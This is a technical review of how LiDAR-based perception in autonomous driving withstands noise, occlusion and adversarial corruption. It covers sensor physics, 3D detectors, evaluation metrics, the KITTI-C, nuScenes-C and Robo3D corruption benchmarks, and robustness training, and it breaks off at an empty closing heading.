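# Robustness of LiDAR perception in autonomous driving to noise, occlusion and adversarial corruption

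## How LiDAR perception works and how it fails

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor emits laser pulses and computes distance from the time their reflections take to return. Most highly automated vehicles carry at least one, often on the roof, alongside cameras and radar. A single scan produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each have a position and a reflected intensity, and neural networks detect cars, people and drivable road in it. The system's robustness is its ability to keep finding the right objects when some points are noisy, missing, hidden or falsified.

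### From laser pulse to point cloud

The sensor fires a pulse a few nanoseconds long and records when a photodetector picks up the reflection, which engineers call a return. The light has covered the distance twice, so

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2.

A laser pulse takes 400 nanoseconds to travel to a car 60 m away and back, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured point by 15 cm. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, describes this direct timing as the most popular method at present. Another design emits a continuous beam of steadily changing frequency and calculates the distance from the frequency difference between outgoing and returning light. Sunlight and other vehicles' lasers disturb the timed pulse but hardly affect the continuous beam, which needs a much better laser.

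A pulse's travel time gives only a distance. The direction comes from the mechanism that points the beam, which in many sensors is a stack of lasers at fixed vertical angles that spins around a vertical axis. Each pulse leaves at a known horizontal angle θ and vertical angle φ, and *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) gives the coordinates of a point at distance r as x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ. An error in the time therefore moves a point only along the beam, towards the sensor or away from it. The LiDAR on the *nuScenes* test cars (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) has 32 beams and turns 20 times a second. It covers angles from 30° below the horizontal to 10° above it, reaches at most 70 m with an accuracy of 2 cm, and produces up to 1.4 million points a second.

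Distance weakens the return. A surface scatters laser light in all directions, and the receiving lens catches a share that shrinks with the square of the distance. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, write the received power as

P = E × (c η A ÷ 2r²) × β × T,

where E is the energy of the pulse, c the speed of light, η the efficiency of the system, A the area of the receiving aperture, r the distance, β the reflectance of the surface and T the transmission through the air, which fog, rain, snow and dust all reduce. Moving a car from 20 m to 60 m costs a factor of nine. Manufacturers cannot simply raise E to compensate, because an eye-safety standard limits it.

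The weak echo has to stand out from sunlight, which reaches the photodetector as a fluctuating background. Most sensors count a signal as a return only if it exceeds a threshold. Guo sets the threshold at five times the standard deviation of the background noise, so that a single comparison triggers falsely less than three times in ten million. The circuit makes about 400 comparisons in the 4 microseconds it allows for an echo, or roughly one false trigger in 9,000 pulses. Lowering the threshold to four standard deviations would extend the sensor's range by about 12% under the square law, but by the same noise formula more than one pulse in a hundred would produce a false point. The trade-off between missed objects and false detections therefore begins in the sensor's electronics, before any neural network runs.

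Sensors also report the strength of each return as its intensity, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, record both intensity and how far the returning pulse has stretched beyond its normal length. In their data, a return that was both faint and stretched was a strong sign of dust, fog or rain, but faintness alone was not. Gupta, Lilienthal and Andreasson (2025), in *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, found that detection accuracy barely changed when they gave every point the same intensity or shuffled the intensities at random. They conclude that the number and arrangement of points on an object's surface matter more to detection than intensity.

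The number of LiDAR points on an object falls quickly with distance. For example, a LiDAR that measures every 0.2° horizontally and every 0.4° vertically can scan the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. At 20 m, neighbouring beams land 7 cm apart horizontally and 14 cm apart vertically, which gives about 26 columns and 11 rows, or some 280 points. At 60 m, the gaps are 21 cm and 42 cm, and about 30 points remain, in three or four rows. Tripling the distance cuts both the number of points and the light returned from each one to a ninth, so a dark or dirty car may lose some of the 30 points because their returns fall below the detection threshold.

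### From points to boxes

A 3D object detector is a neural network that takes the point cloud and outputs a labelled 3D box with a confidence score for each object it finds. The convolutional networks commonly used for image recognition take a regular grid of pixels as input, whereas a point cloud is an unordered list of points that leaves most of the space empty. Detectors differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch.

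Some detectors work directly on the points. *PointRCNN* (2019) first separates foreground points from background points, proposes boxes from the foreground points, and then refines each box in a second stage. Working on the points keeps their exact positions, but grouping them with their neighbours is slow, and *PointLAM* (2026) also lists difficulty in capturing wider context as a drawback. Voxel-based detectors, now a mainstream approach, divide space into small 3D cells (voxels), compute a list of numbers that summarises the points in each occupied cell, and run 3D convolutions over the result.

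Pillar-based detectors don't divide space vertically. *PointPillars* (2018) divides the ground plane into square cells and encodes the column above each cell as one pixel of an overhead image, which ordinary 2D convolutions can process. The original network processed 62 scans a second, two to four times faster than its competitors. This design reduces resolution, however. In the version that Sun and colleagues trained, each cell is 0.33 m wide, so a pedestrian covers about three cells by three.

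A fourth representation, the range image, keeps the sensor's layout, with one row per vertical angle, one column per horizontal angle and the distance as the pixel value. It stores no empty space, but neighbouring pixels may represent points 40 m apart in depth. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) also includes hybrids that combine voxels with individual points.

Whatever the representation, the last part of the network, called the head, turns the features into boxes. Older heads start from preset boxes of typical size and adjust them. Many newer ones predict a map of likely object centres and place a box at each peak. Each box is described by seven numbers, three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. It also has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is used to rank the boxes. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object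 Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) gives one common form of the score, the square root of the product of the class probability and the network's estimate of how well the box fits. For example, a box with a class probability of 0.9 and an estimated fit of 0.5 scores 0.67. The network outputs both the box and the score, so a change to the points can alter either one.

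### How researchers score a detector

Evaluators check whether a predicted box is correct by comparing it with a box drawn by a human annotator. Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume the two boxes share, divided by the volume they cover together. A predicted box of the right size that lies 0.5 m too far forward on a 4.5 m car has an IoU of 4.0 ÷ 5.0 = 0.8. Sun and colleagues require 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a box shifted 0.8 m forward or 0.32 m sideways falls below the vehicle threshold and counts as both a missed car and a false alarm.

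Average precision (AP) combines these verdicts. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold lets in more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Sun and colleagues compute

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

which takes, at each level of recall r, the best precision p available at that recall or a higher one, and averages over all levels. Suppose a scene holds four cars and a detector outputs five boxes, which from the highest score to the lowest are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Up to a recall of one half the precision is 1. Up to three quarters it is 0.75, because three of the first four boxes are right. The fourth car never appears, so the last quarter contributes nothing, and AP comes to 50 + 18.75 = 68.75. Mean average precision (mAP) averages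 AP over object classes.

Most scores in this field come from three public datasets. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe and published in 2012, has 7,481 training and 7,518 test point clouds, according to *Object Detection Evaluation*. It has no recordings made at night or in rain. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, which gives KITTI's rules for camera images, requires detections to overlap the labelled box by 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, and grades objects as easy, moderate or hard partly by visibility. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, recorded with one 32-beam LiDAR. The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of the same length from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with five LiDARs, and about 12 million labelled 3D boxes. Researchers call these datasets clean because nobody has artificially degraded the recordings, although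 about a fifth of the nuScenes frames come from rainy drives.

nuScenes departs from the others in one respect that affects comparisons. It counts a box as correct if its centre lies within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m of the true centre on the ground plane, and averages the results for the four distances. Caesar and colleagues chose this because a slim object such as a pedestrian can have zero overlap after a small shift. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds the reason that sparse points often do not suffice to establish an object's exact extent. A score of 60 on nuScenes and a score of 60 on Waymo Open therefore do not mean the same thing.

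Distance has a large effect on detection accuracy, even on clean data. Sun and colleagues trained a version of PointPillars and measured a vehicle AP of 82.3 within 30 m, 59.2 between 30 and 50 m, and 35.7 beyond 50 m. The last figure is low partly because the metric penalizes vertical errors. When they compared the boxes only from above, ignoring height, the AP beyond 50 m was 64.8, so the network was detecting many distant cars but getting the vertical position or size of their boxes wrong. Such errors are tolerable for deciding whether to brake.

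Detectors have improved a great deal since. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Waymo model of nearly 500 million parameters on 50 million driving examples. It reached an overall AP of 86.7 on the Waymo validation set, where PointPillars scores 69.0. The model uses sensor fusion (combining LiDAR with cameras or radar), but fusion explains little of the gain. On a stricter measure that also rewards the correct heading, a smaller version scored 74.9 with LiDAR alone and 76.1 with cameras and a prior map of surfaces added. Large-scale pre-training and a further stage on human-labelled data helped more, raising the smaller model's score on the same measure from 66.8 to 75.7. *PALIN* (2026) notes that detectors relying on LiDAR geometry alone still struggle with sparse distant points and occlusion.

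These scores leave out objects that are completely hidden. Sun and colleagues ignore every labelled object without a LiDAR point in it, and nuScenes excludes objects with neither a LiDAR nor a radar return. This is fair for ranking detectors, since no network can find a car that returns no points. But it also means that missing a child completely hidden behind a van does not lower a detector's AP, so a near-perfect score does not rule out a dangerous blind corner.

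### Noise, occlusion and adversarial corruption

LiDAR points go wrong for three kinds of reason. Adversarial corruption is any change that someone chose in order to make the detector fail, whatever the means. Occlusion happens when something else in the scene blocks the straight line from the sensor to the object, without anyone intending the detector to fail. Noise covers all other cases, in which points are wrong, missing or spurious by chance.

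Noise includes false triggers from sunlight, a few centimetres of jitter in every distance measurement, and weather interference. Gupta and colleagues list three effects of rain, snow and fog: scattered points that belong to no object, a shorter range and weaker intensities. Occlusion can only remove points from an object. An attacker can add, remove or shift points, and Chandorkar and colleagues test all three kinds of attack. All five of their attacks alter recorded point clouds in software, and four use access to the detector's internals, so the results show how fragile the networks are but not what an attacker at the roadside could achieve.

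Some failures are hard to classify because the same gap in a scan can have different causes. For example, a scan may have a gap where the rear of a car 30 m ahead should return about 120 points. If mud that landed on the sensor's window by chance blocked those beams, the cause is noise, because the mud affects the sensor and is not part of the scene. If a van has pulled in between, the cause is occlusion. If someone placed a large board there so that the vehicle will not detect the car, the cause is adversarial corruption, even though the board blocks the light just as the van does. Mud smeared on the window on purpose and a laser aimed at the sensor to suppress the returns are also adversarial corruption.

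The point cloud gives some clues to why a car is missing from it. A van or a board in front of the car produces its own points, nearer than the car, while mud on the sensor produces none, or a few at almost no distance. As the vehicle moves, a gap caused by mud stays at the same angle to the sensor, whereas a van's shadow shifts with the viewpoint. But the data can't distinguish a van that happens to block the car from a board placed to hide it, because both block the light in the same way.

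Noise, occlusion and adversarial attacks each call for a different kind of evidence. For noise such as rain, a developer can count failures over many drives and expect a similar rate in similar rain. Benchmarks with simulated corruption summarize such losses in a single corruption score. Against occlusion, a better detector helps only while some points on the object remain. When none remain, the vehicle needs an earlier scan, a sensor in another position or a lower speed. Average failure rates are not informative against an attacker, who looks for the rare arrangement that works and repeats it. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attacked targets for which the intended failure occurs.

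The effects of occlusion, noise and attacks also add up. A car at 60 m with half its rear behind a hedge has about 15 points left, and a little snow or a modest attack is enough to remove the rest.

### Missed objects, phantom objects and the distance to stop

For the vehicle, these failures result in missed objects, where the detector outputs no usable box for a real object, or phantom objects, where it outputs a box around nothing. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold reduces misses but adds phantoms, as lowering the trigger threshold does inside the sensor. Chandorkar and colleagues report that planning software, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, typically accepts boxes with confidence as low as 0.10 or 0.15 to miss as little as possible. This leaves more phantoms for later stages to remove.

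A single bad scan rarely matters much, because a tracker links detections over time. In the tracker that Sun and colleagues built, each object has a score, capped at 3, that rises with every matching detection and drops by 0.3 after each scan without one. At ten scans a second, a car with the maximum score can go undetected for a full second before its score reaches zero. During that time, the tracker estimates the car's position by assuming constant velocity. It will also keep tracking a false object that was detected often enough, even after the detections stop. Misses were still more common than false alarms in their results, at 40.0% and 17.3% of the number of labelled vehicles respectively.

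How long a miss may last depends on speed. A vehicle travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), a car travels about 8 m during a half-second reaction and another 20 m while braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The table gives the stopping distance at other speeds and the number of points that the rear of a car returns at that distance, for the same 0.2° by 0.4° scan pattern.

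| Speed | Reaction, 0.5 s | Braking, 7 m/s² | Total | Points on a car's rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 5 m | 9 m | about 1,300 |
| 60 km/h | 8 m | 20 m | 28 m | about 140 |
| 100 km/h | 14 m | 55 m | 69 m | about 23 |
| 130 km/h | 18 m | 93 m | 111 m | about 9 |

In town, the detector has plenty of LiDAR points at the distance where it must decide. On a motorway, it must decide from about two dozen points or fewer, at or beyond the 70 m range of the nuScenes sensor and the 75 m radius within which Waymo's annotators labelled objects. Scores from these datasets are therefore poor evidence about performance at motorway speeds. On a slippery road, the same limit applies at speeds closer to those in town, because the car takes longer to stop. With braking at only 3.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 60 km/h grows to 48 m.

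Detecting an obstacle late is often nearly as bad as missing it. If a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h first detects a stopped car at 20 m instead of 28 m, it has less than 12 m left to brake after its reaction time and hits the car at about 38 km/h.

Braking for a phantom, an object that does not exist, can cause a rear-end collision. If a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for a phantom, a human driver following 15 m behind at the same speed, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, covers 25 m before starting to brake. Even with equally good brakes, the gap is 10 m too short. On an empty road, the same phantom delays the vehicle by only a few seconds.

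## Simulated corruption: the KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Robo3D benchmarks

A corruption benchmark measures how a detector's score changes when clean LiDAR scans are damaged in software, for example to simulate snow. Its makers take scans with labelled boxes, alter the points by a fixed rule, leave the boxes unchanged and score the detector again, so any change in the score comes from the alteration. Real recordings cannot isolate the effect of snow in this way, because nobody can record the same public road in clear weather and in snow with every car in the same place. Existing bad-weather datasets mostly come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the detector's training data, and these differences can also affect the score.

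### Building the damaged test sets

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang et al., 2023) defines 27 corruptions with five severities each and uses them to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C from the validation scans of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu et al., 2023) applies eight corruptions at three severities to the same three datasets and to SemanticKITTI, which gives every point a class label. The 3,769 KITTI validation scans become 3,769 × 8 × 3 = 90,456 corrupted ones. Both benchmarks include a KITTI-C and a nuScenes-C, but the contents differ, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

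Both groups used published networks or trained new ones in the usual way on clean data, so the test was each network's first exposure to the corruptions.

Dong and colleagues sort their 27 corruptions into five levels:

| Level | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather | snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | LiDAR: fewer points, missing patches, crosstalk, lost field of view, and Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise; camera: Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise |
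| Motion | faulty motion compensation, moving objects, camera blur |
| Object | only inside the labelled boxes: fewer points, missing patches, three kinds of noise, shear, scaling, rotation |
| Alignment | LiDAR and camera disagree about position or time |

KITTI-C includes 24 of the 27 corruptions, because KITTI lacks the timestamps, vehicle positions and all-round labels that the other three need. *Robo3D* tests LiDAR alone. Its eight corruptions are fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk, incomplete echoes and a change to a sparser sensor.

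### The rules

For fog, rain and snow, the benchmarks use published simulators that calculate how water or ice weakens and scatters each laser pulse. Most of the other corruptions take a few lines of code.

Jitter moves every point by a small random amount:

x′ = x + o₁, y′ = y + o₂, z′ = z + o₃,

where each offset o comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Dong and colleagues use jitter for ranging errors, with σ from 2 to 10 cm. *Robo3D* uses the same rule for the blur that a bumpy road causes, with σ as high as 40 cm on nuScenes.

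Crosstalk occurs when a sensor picks up pulses from another vehicle's LiDAR. Simulations imitate it by moving a few randomly chosen points a long way. Dong and colleagues' version moves between 0.4% and 2% of the points, with a standard deviation of 3 m.

The missing-beams corruption simulates dust or insects on the sensor by deleting all the points from randomly chosen beams. To simulate incomplete echoes, the weak returns from dark cars, Kong and colleagues delete 75%, 85% or 95% of the points on vehicles and two-wheelers but keep the labelled boxes. At the strongest setting, a car's rear that returned 280 points at 20 m keeps 14, and one that returned 30 points at 60 m keeps one or two.

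To simulate a partial loss of the field of view, Dong and colleagues keep only the points in a sector ahead of the vehicle, which is 210° wide at the mildest setting and 90° at the most severe. They keep the labels behind and beside the vehicle, so the detector's score falls when it misses cars for which it has no points.

A vehicle at 60 km/h travels 0.8 m in the twentieth of a second that the nuScenes LiDAR takes to complete one turn. Motion compensation corrects for this by using the vehicle's estimated position and heading to put all the points into one coordinate system. Dong and colleagues add random errors to that estimate, which they describe as small, but the displacement caused by a rotation error grows with distance. If their settings are standard deviations, the mildest (0.02 in the rotation matrix) displaces a point 50 m away by about 1 m and the strongest (0.10) by about 5 m,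 far more than the 10 cm of their strongest jitter.

### Three scores

The relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of its clean score that a detector loses:

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) ÷ AP_clean,

where AP_cor is the average over all corruptions and severities. PV-RCNN, a detector that combines voxels with individual points, has an AP of 84.39 for cars of moderate difficulty on clean KITTI scans. Over the 19 corruptions in KITTI-C that affect point clouds it averages 72.59. Its RCE is therefore (84.39 − 72.59) ÷ 84.39 = 14%.

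Kong and colleagues compare each model with a baseline instead. For corruption i, with the accuracy Acc on a scale from 0 to 100, the corruption error is

CE_i = 100 × Σ(100 − Acc of the model) ÷ Σ(100 − Acc of the baseline),

summed over the three severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages CE over the eight corruptions. The baseline is CenterPoint, a detector that predicts a map of object centres, or for segmentation the voxel network MinkUNet. On their KITTI-C, PointPillars averages 35.77 in snow and CenterPoint 48.56, so the corruption error of PointPillars is 64.23 ÷ 51.44, or 125%.

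Robo3D's resilience rate divides a model's corrupted score by its own clean score, and the mean resilience rate (mRR) averages this over the corruptions. PointPillars scores 66.70 on clean scans and 35.77 in snow, so its resilience rate in snow is 54%. Resilience rate and RCE contain the same information because they add up to 100%. A resilience rate can exceed 100%, as PointRCNN's does on wet ground (102%). That simulation removes or weakens only ground points, which the detector does not depend on to find cars.

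### Large losses from a few corruptions

PV-RCNN has an average RCE of 14%, but most of the corruptions hardly affect it. Randomly deleting 6% to 30% of the points lowers its AP by 1.6 points, and crosstalk lowers it by 2.1. Snow lowers AP by 32 points, rain by 33, fast-moving objects by 30 and sheared car shapes by 37. These four of the 19 corruptions account for almost three fifths of the model's total AP loss.

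The losses on nuScenes-C are just as uneven. The table shows the mAP of CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, and BEVFusion, which merges LiDAR and camera features in one overhead map. The last row gives each model's average over the 21 corruptions that affect a LiDAR detector.

| Corruption | CenterPoint | RCE | BEVFusion | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.28 | – | 68.45 | – |
| Crosstalk | 56.64 | 4% | 67.32 | 2% |
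| Snow | 55.90 | 6% | 62.84 | 8% |
| Gaussian jitter | 45.79 | 23% | 60.64 | 11% |
| Moving objects | 44.30 | 25% | 51.63 | 25% |
| Lost field of view | 20.84 | 65% | 27.17 | 60% |
| Faulty motion compensation | 11.02 | 81% | 27.57 | 60% |
| Average of 21 | 49.81 | 16% | 60.53 | 12% |

The two largest losses come partly from how the benchmark defines the corruptions. Losing part of the field of view leaves the LiDAR covering 150° of 360° on average. If objects were spread evenly around the vehicle, a detector that worked as well as before within that sector would keep about 42% of its score. CenterPoint keeps 35%, so most of its loss comes from objects outside the sensor's view, which no better network could recover from a single LiDAR scan. Faulty motion compensation is so destructive because its errors reach metres at long range. Dong and colleagues conclude that motion-level corruptions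 threaten detectors most, but that ranking depends on how strong they made each corruption, and they had no common scale for comparing a rotation error with a snowfall rate.

Either failure would still be serious in a vehicle. A car has to detect when it has lost its view to the side, and a detector that outputs fewer boxes does not provide that information. Counting the returns in each direction could reveal the gap without a neural network.

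### Cameras help until they fail too

BEVFusion loses only 11% of its score to jitter, half as much as CenterPoint, because the camera images remain sharp. It loses 60% when the LiDAR's field of view shrinks, even though the cameras still cover the full circle, which suggests that it cannot locate objects without LiDAR points.

Fusion models differ in which sensor they depend on. FUTR3D loses an average of 12.9% under camera noise, compared with 2.5% for TransFusion. When motion compensation fails and the point cloud becomes unreliable, FUTR3D still reaches an mAP of 31.87, while TransFusion reaches only 9.01. Dong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness to bad images and to bad point clouds.

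Camera-LiDAR fusion loses its advantage when both sensors are degraded. On KITTI-C, Focals Conv, a detector that attaches image features to LiDAR points, scores 82.14 under Gaussian LiDAR jitter, while the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN falls to 65.11. In simulated fog, which affects both the image and the point cloud, Focals Conv drops to 44.55 and PV-RCNN stays at 79.47. In snow, they score 34.77 and 52.35 respectively. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both LiDAR and camera data, Focals Conv fell below the LiDAR-only detectors. The weather most likely to degrade a vehicle's LiDAR also degrades its cameras, so tests that corrupt only one sensor make fusion look more robust than it is.

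Random errors in the calibration between LiDAR and camera also halve Focals Conv's score, from 85.88 to 43.01, but barely lower BEVFusion's on nuScenes-C. A plausible reason is that Focals Conv looks up image features for individual points, so a small calibration error makes it fetch features of the wrong object, while BEVFusion combines the sensors on a coarser overhead map.

Newer fusion models score much higher. *MambaFusion* (2026) reaches an mAP of 68.5 on a set of 20 nuScenes-C corruptions, about what BEVFusion scored on clean data in 2023, with an RCE of 8.55%. It is still weak in snow, where it trails an earlier fusion model, RoboFusion, by 1.9 points. The MambaFusion paper attributes this to both sensors degrading at once. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) includes a separate group of tests with LiDAR and cameras corrupted together.

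Repairing damaged features before fusion also helps with some corruptions. The method in *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) improves the score on 11 of 21 corruptions, with the largest gains in strong sunlight (6.6 points) and crosstalk (5.5). Its results cover only the second of the five severity levels, whereas the published scores listed beside them average all five, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

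### Do more accurate detectors resist corruption better?

Dong and colleagues compare detectors' scores after corruption and find that robustness largely follows clean accuracy. Kong and colleagues warn in *Robo3D* that detectors with higher clean scores are becoming less resilient, but they measure resilience as the share of the clean score that remains after corruption. This difference in measures explains most of the disagreement.

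In *Robo3D*'s nuScenes results, CenterPoint scores higher than PointPillars under corruption but loses a larger share of its clean score. The results use the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in an object's size, heading and other properties. The high-resolution version of CenterPoint has the best clean NDS of the five detectors, 50.31, and averages 37.9 under corruption, keeping 75.3% of its clean score. It also has the lowest mCE, 95.8. PointPillars has the worst clean NDS, 43.33, and averages 33.5 under corruption, keeping 77.2%. On Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C, PointPillars likewise has a slightly lower RCE than CenterPoint (15.4% against 16.0%) but less than half its corrupted mAP (23.4 against 49.8).

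The absolute score matters more for a vehicle, because a missed car is equally dangerous whether or not the detector would have found it on a clear day. The relative score indicates how far a clean benchmark overstates a detector's performance in bad conditions. More accurate detectors are not always less resilient. On *Robo3D*'s Waymo data, PV-RCNN++ has the best clean score, the lowest mCE and the highest mRR.

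In segmentation, a network can be more accurate than the baseline on clean scans and still make more errors under corruption. Accuracy is usually measured by mean IoU (mIoU), which for each class divides the number of correctly labelled points by the number that either the network or the human annotators assigned to the class, and then averages over classes. On clean SemanticKITTI scans, WaffleIron, a network that works on individual points, has an mIoU of 66.0, against 62.8 for the MinkUNet baseline. Its mCE is 109.5, so it makes more errors than the baseline under corruption in absolute terms. Much of this is due to crosstalk, which lowers WaffleIron's mIoU to 22.5 but MinkUNet's only to 58.3.

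### Why rankings change between datasets

The segmentation network GFNet has an mCE of 108.7 on SemanticKITTI-C, which is worse than the baseline, but 92.6 on nuScenes-C, the best in the original comparison. Under crosstalk, its error is twice the baseline's on one dataset and less than half the baseline's on the other. Results like this make it risky to choose a network for one vehicle based on a ranking from a different sensor.

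Corruptions with the same name can differ in strength between datasets, which partly explains why scores differ. *Robo3D* moves at most 1% of the points for crosstalk on SemanticKITTI but between 3% and 12% on nuScenes. The stronger corruption could explain why the baseline's crosstalk score falls from 58.3 on SemanticKITTI-C to 26.6 on nuScenes-C, but not why GFNet's rises from 17.1 to 66.8.

The sensors also differ, with 64 LiDAR beams in KITTI and 32 in nuScenes. Kong and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on sparse scans learn to tolerate local noise but become more fragile when points disappear across the whole scene. Their detector results are consistent with the first part of this conjecture. PointPillars keeps 88% of its score on nuScenes-C with jitter of 20 to 40 cm, but only 71% on KITTI-C with jitter of 4 to 10 cm.

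The scoring rules probably contribute to that gap, because an imprecisely placed box is more likely to count as correct under nuScenes' centre-distance rule than under KITTI's overlap rule.

Training data also matter. In Dong and colleagues' benchmarks, simulated rain lowers PointPillars' score from 78.41 to 36.18 on KITTI-C and from 59.13 to 34.85 on Waymo-C, but leaves it at 27.7 on nuScenes-C. They suggest that the detectors had already learned to handle rain from the rainy drives in nuScenes, which KITTI lacks.

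### Training networks to withstand damage

If training on rainy data protects a detector against rain, training on artificially corrupted data might protect it against other corruptions. Kong and colleagues tested three remedies on MinkUNet with SemanticKITTI-C.

The most effective augmentation was scene mixing, which cuts regions out of different training scans and combines them into one. The combined scenes don't resemble real streets, so the network cannot rely on a familiar layout. Mixing cut the mCE from 100 to 86.0 and raised the clean mIoU from 62.8 to 69.2. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping, rotating or scaling a scan, gave much less protection.

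Varying the voxel size helps because no single size suits every corruption. A network assigns a point to a voxel by dividing its coordinates by the voxel's edge length l and rounding down:

v = floor(x ÷ l), and likewise for y and z.

A jittered point usually stays in the same cell when voxels are large, but small voxels keep stray points from snowflakes separate from the points of real surfaces. Kong and colleagues therefore vary the voxel size slightly at random during training. This lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) from 100 to 97.4 without mixing, and from 86.0 to 84.5 with it.

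The remaining remedy uses two copies of the network. The teacher copy receives the full scan and the student copy the same scan with 40% or 60% of its points deleted at random. The training loss is

L = L_full + L_part + α₁ L_part→full + α₂ L_full→part.

L_full and L_part penalize wrong labels in the full and partial copies of the scan. L_part→full penalizes differences between the teacher's output and the student's output after interpolation to the full scan, which trains the network to fill in what is missing. L_full→part compares the two outputs at the points the student received. Kong and colleagues delete points at random instead of imitating one of their corruptions, because the pattern of damage on a real road is hard to predict. Together with variable voxels and mixing, this brought mCE to 83.2 and lowered clean mIoU by about one point.

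The gains are uneven even there. After mixing, the last two remedies lowered the corruption error from 85 to 67 for a change of sensor and from 88 to 77 for fog. But they raised it from 78 to 101 on wet ground, which cancels the benefit of mixing.

Detectors have benefited less than segmentation networks from training meant to improve robustness. The same teacher–student training lowered CenterPoint's mCE on Waymo data only from 100 to 99.05. Dong and colleagues tried three kinds of point-cloud augmentation. The best raised the KITTI-C score of SECOND, a voxel-based detector, from 70.45 to 71.29, but all three lowered PV-RCNN's score by more than 4 points. Combined with image augmentation, they cut Focals Conv's score from 71.87 to between 25 and 55.

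### Smaller and faster networks in 2026

In October 2026 Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, reported better results for detectors by training directly on corrupted scans. They make one damaged copy of every clean training scan, using one of six corruptions: fewer points, extra points, jitter, background clutter, rain or snow. Seven existing detectors then process both versions, and their combined detections give each pair a sensitivity score:

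u = average change in confidence + average loss of box overlap + 0.5 × share of unmatched boxes.

For example, suppose the detectors find four cars in the clean scan and three in the damaged one. If confidence changes by 0.2 on average and the matching boxes overlap by 80%, then u = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525. Training runs through all clean and damaged scans in order of rising u, so that the network learns from the least affected scenes first.

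Han and colleagues also shrink the network. For PointRCNN, they cut the width of most layers to about 70% and process fewer points and neighbours. On KITTI, this raises the AP for cars under corruption from 61.03 to 64.35 and lowers the clean AP from 80.65 to 80.04. It also reduces the time per scan from 48 to 38 milliseconds and peak memory from 408 to 188 MB. Averaged over two datasets, two detectors and three object classes, AP under corruption improves by 4.03 points.

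Much of this gain comes from training on damaged scans. The full-size PointRCNN, trained on the same mixture of clean and damaged scans, reaches 64.73, slightly more than the small one. Training in order of sensitivity also helps, as a full-size network reaches 67.12 that way and 64.86 in random order. Shrinking the network mainly saves time and memory without losing the benefit.

The test is easier than the one in the 2023 benchmarks because the training and test scans contain the same six corruptions at the same severity. The results therefore show that a detector can learn to handle corruptions it was trained on, but not how well it handles others. Distance also limits the gains. On ONCE, another driving dataset, PointRCNN gains 15 points for cars within 30 m but only 0.02 beyond 50 m. Training cannot restore laser returns the sensor never received, and at motorway speeds the vehicle has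 to make decisions about objects that far away. For pedestrians on KITTI, the smaller SECOND gains 0.8 points under corruption but loses 6.1 on clean scans, a poor trade-off for a vehicle that mostly drives in good weather.

Han and colleagues measured speed on a desktop graphics card. A vehicle's computer is much slower, as Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues show in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (September 2026). They ran networks on *Robo3D*'s corrupted data and timed them on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer module for vehicles and robots. They count a network as real-time if it finishes one scan before the next arrives, which means more than 20 scans a second for nuScenes and more than 10 for SemanticKITTI.

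None of the listed speeds meets that standard. The fastest network on nuScenes-C, HARP-NeXt, processes 14.1 scans a second, compared with 100 on a desktop card. It is the most accurate on clean scans, at 77.1 mIoU, but has an mCE of 105.7 and drops to 34.9 mIoU under motion blur. On SemanticKITTI-C, the fastest is SalsaNext, with 9.2 scans a second and an mCE of 116.1. FRNet is much more robust, with an mCE of 99.5, but processes only 2.5 scans a second. At 60 km/h, the vehicle travels 6.7 m while FRNet processes one scan, so FRNet would either skip most scans or deliver old information.

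The study's robustness figures are less new than its timings. Abou Haidar and colleagues write that they retrained every model, but their corruption scores for WaffleIron, CENet and Cylinder3D on nuScenes-C match those on the public leaderboard of Kong and colleagues to the decimal. FRNet's mCE on nuScenes-C, however, is 98.6 on the leaderboard and 103.7 in the 2026 study, so a different training run is enough to move a network from better than the baseline to worse.

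### Limits of the method

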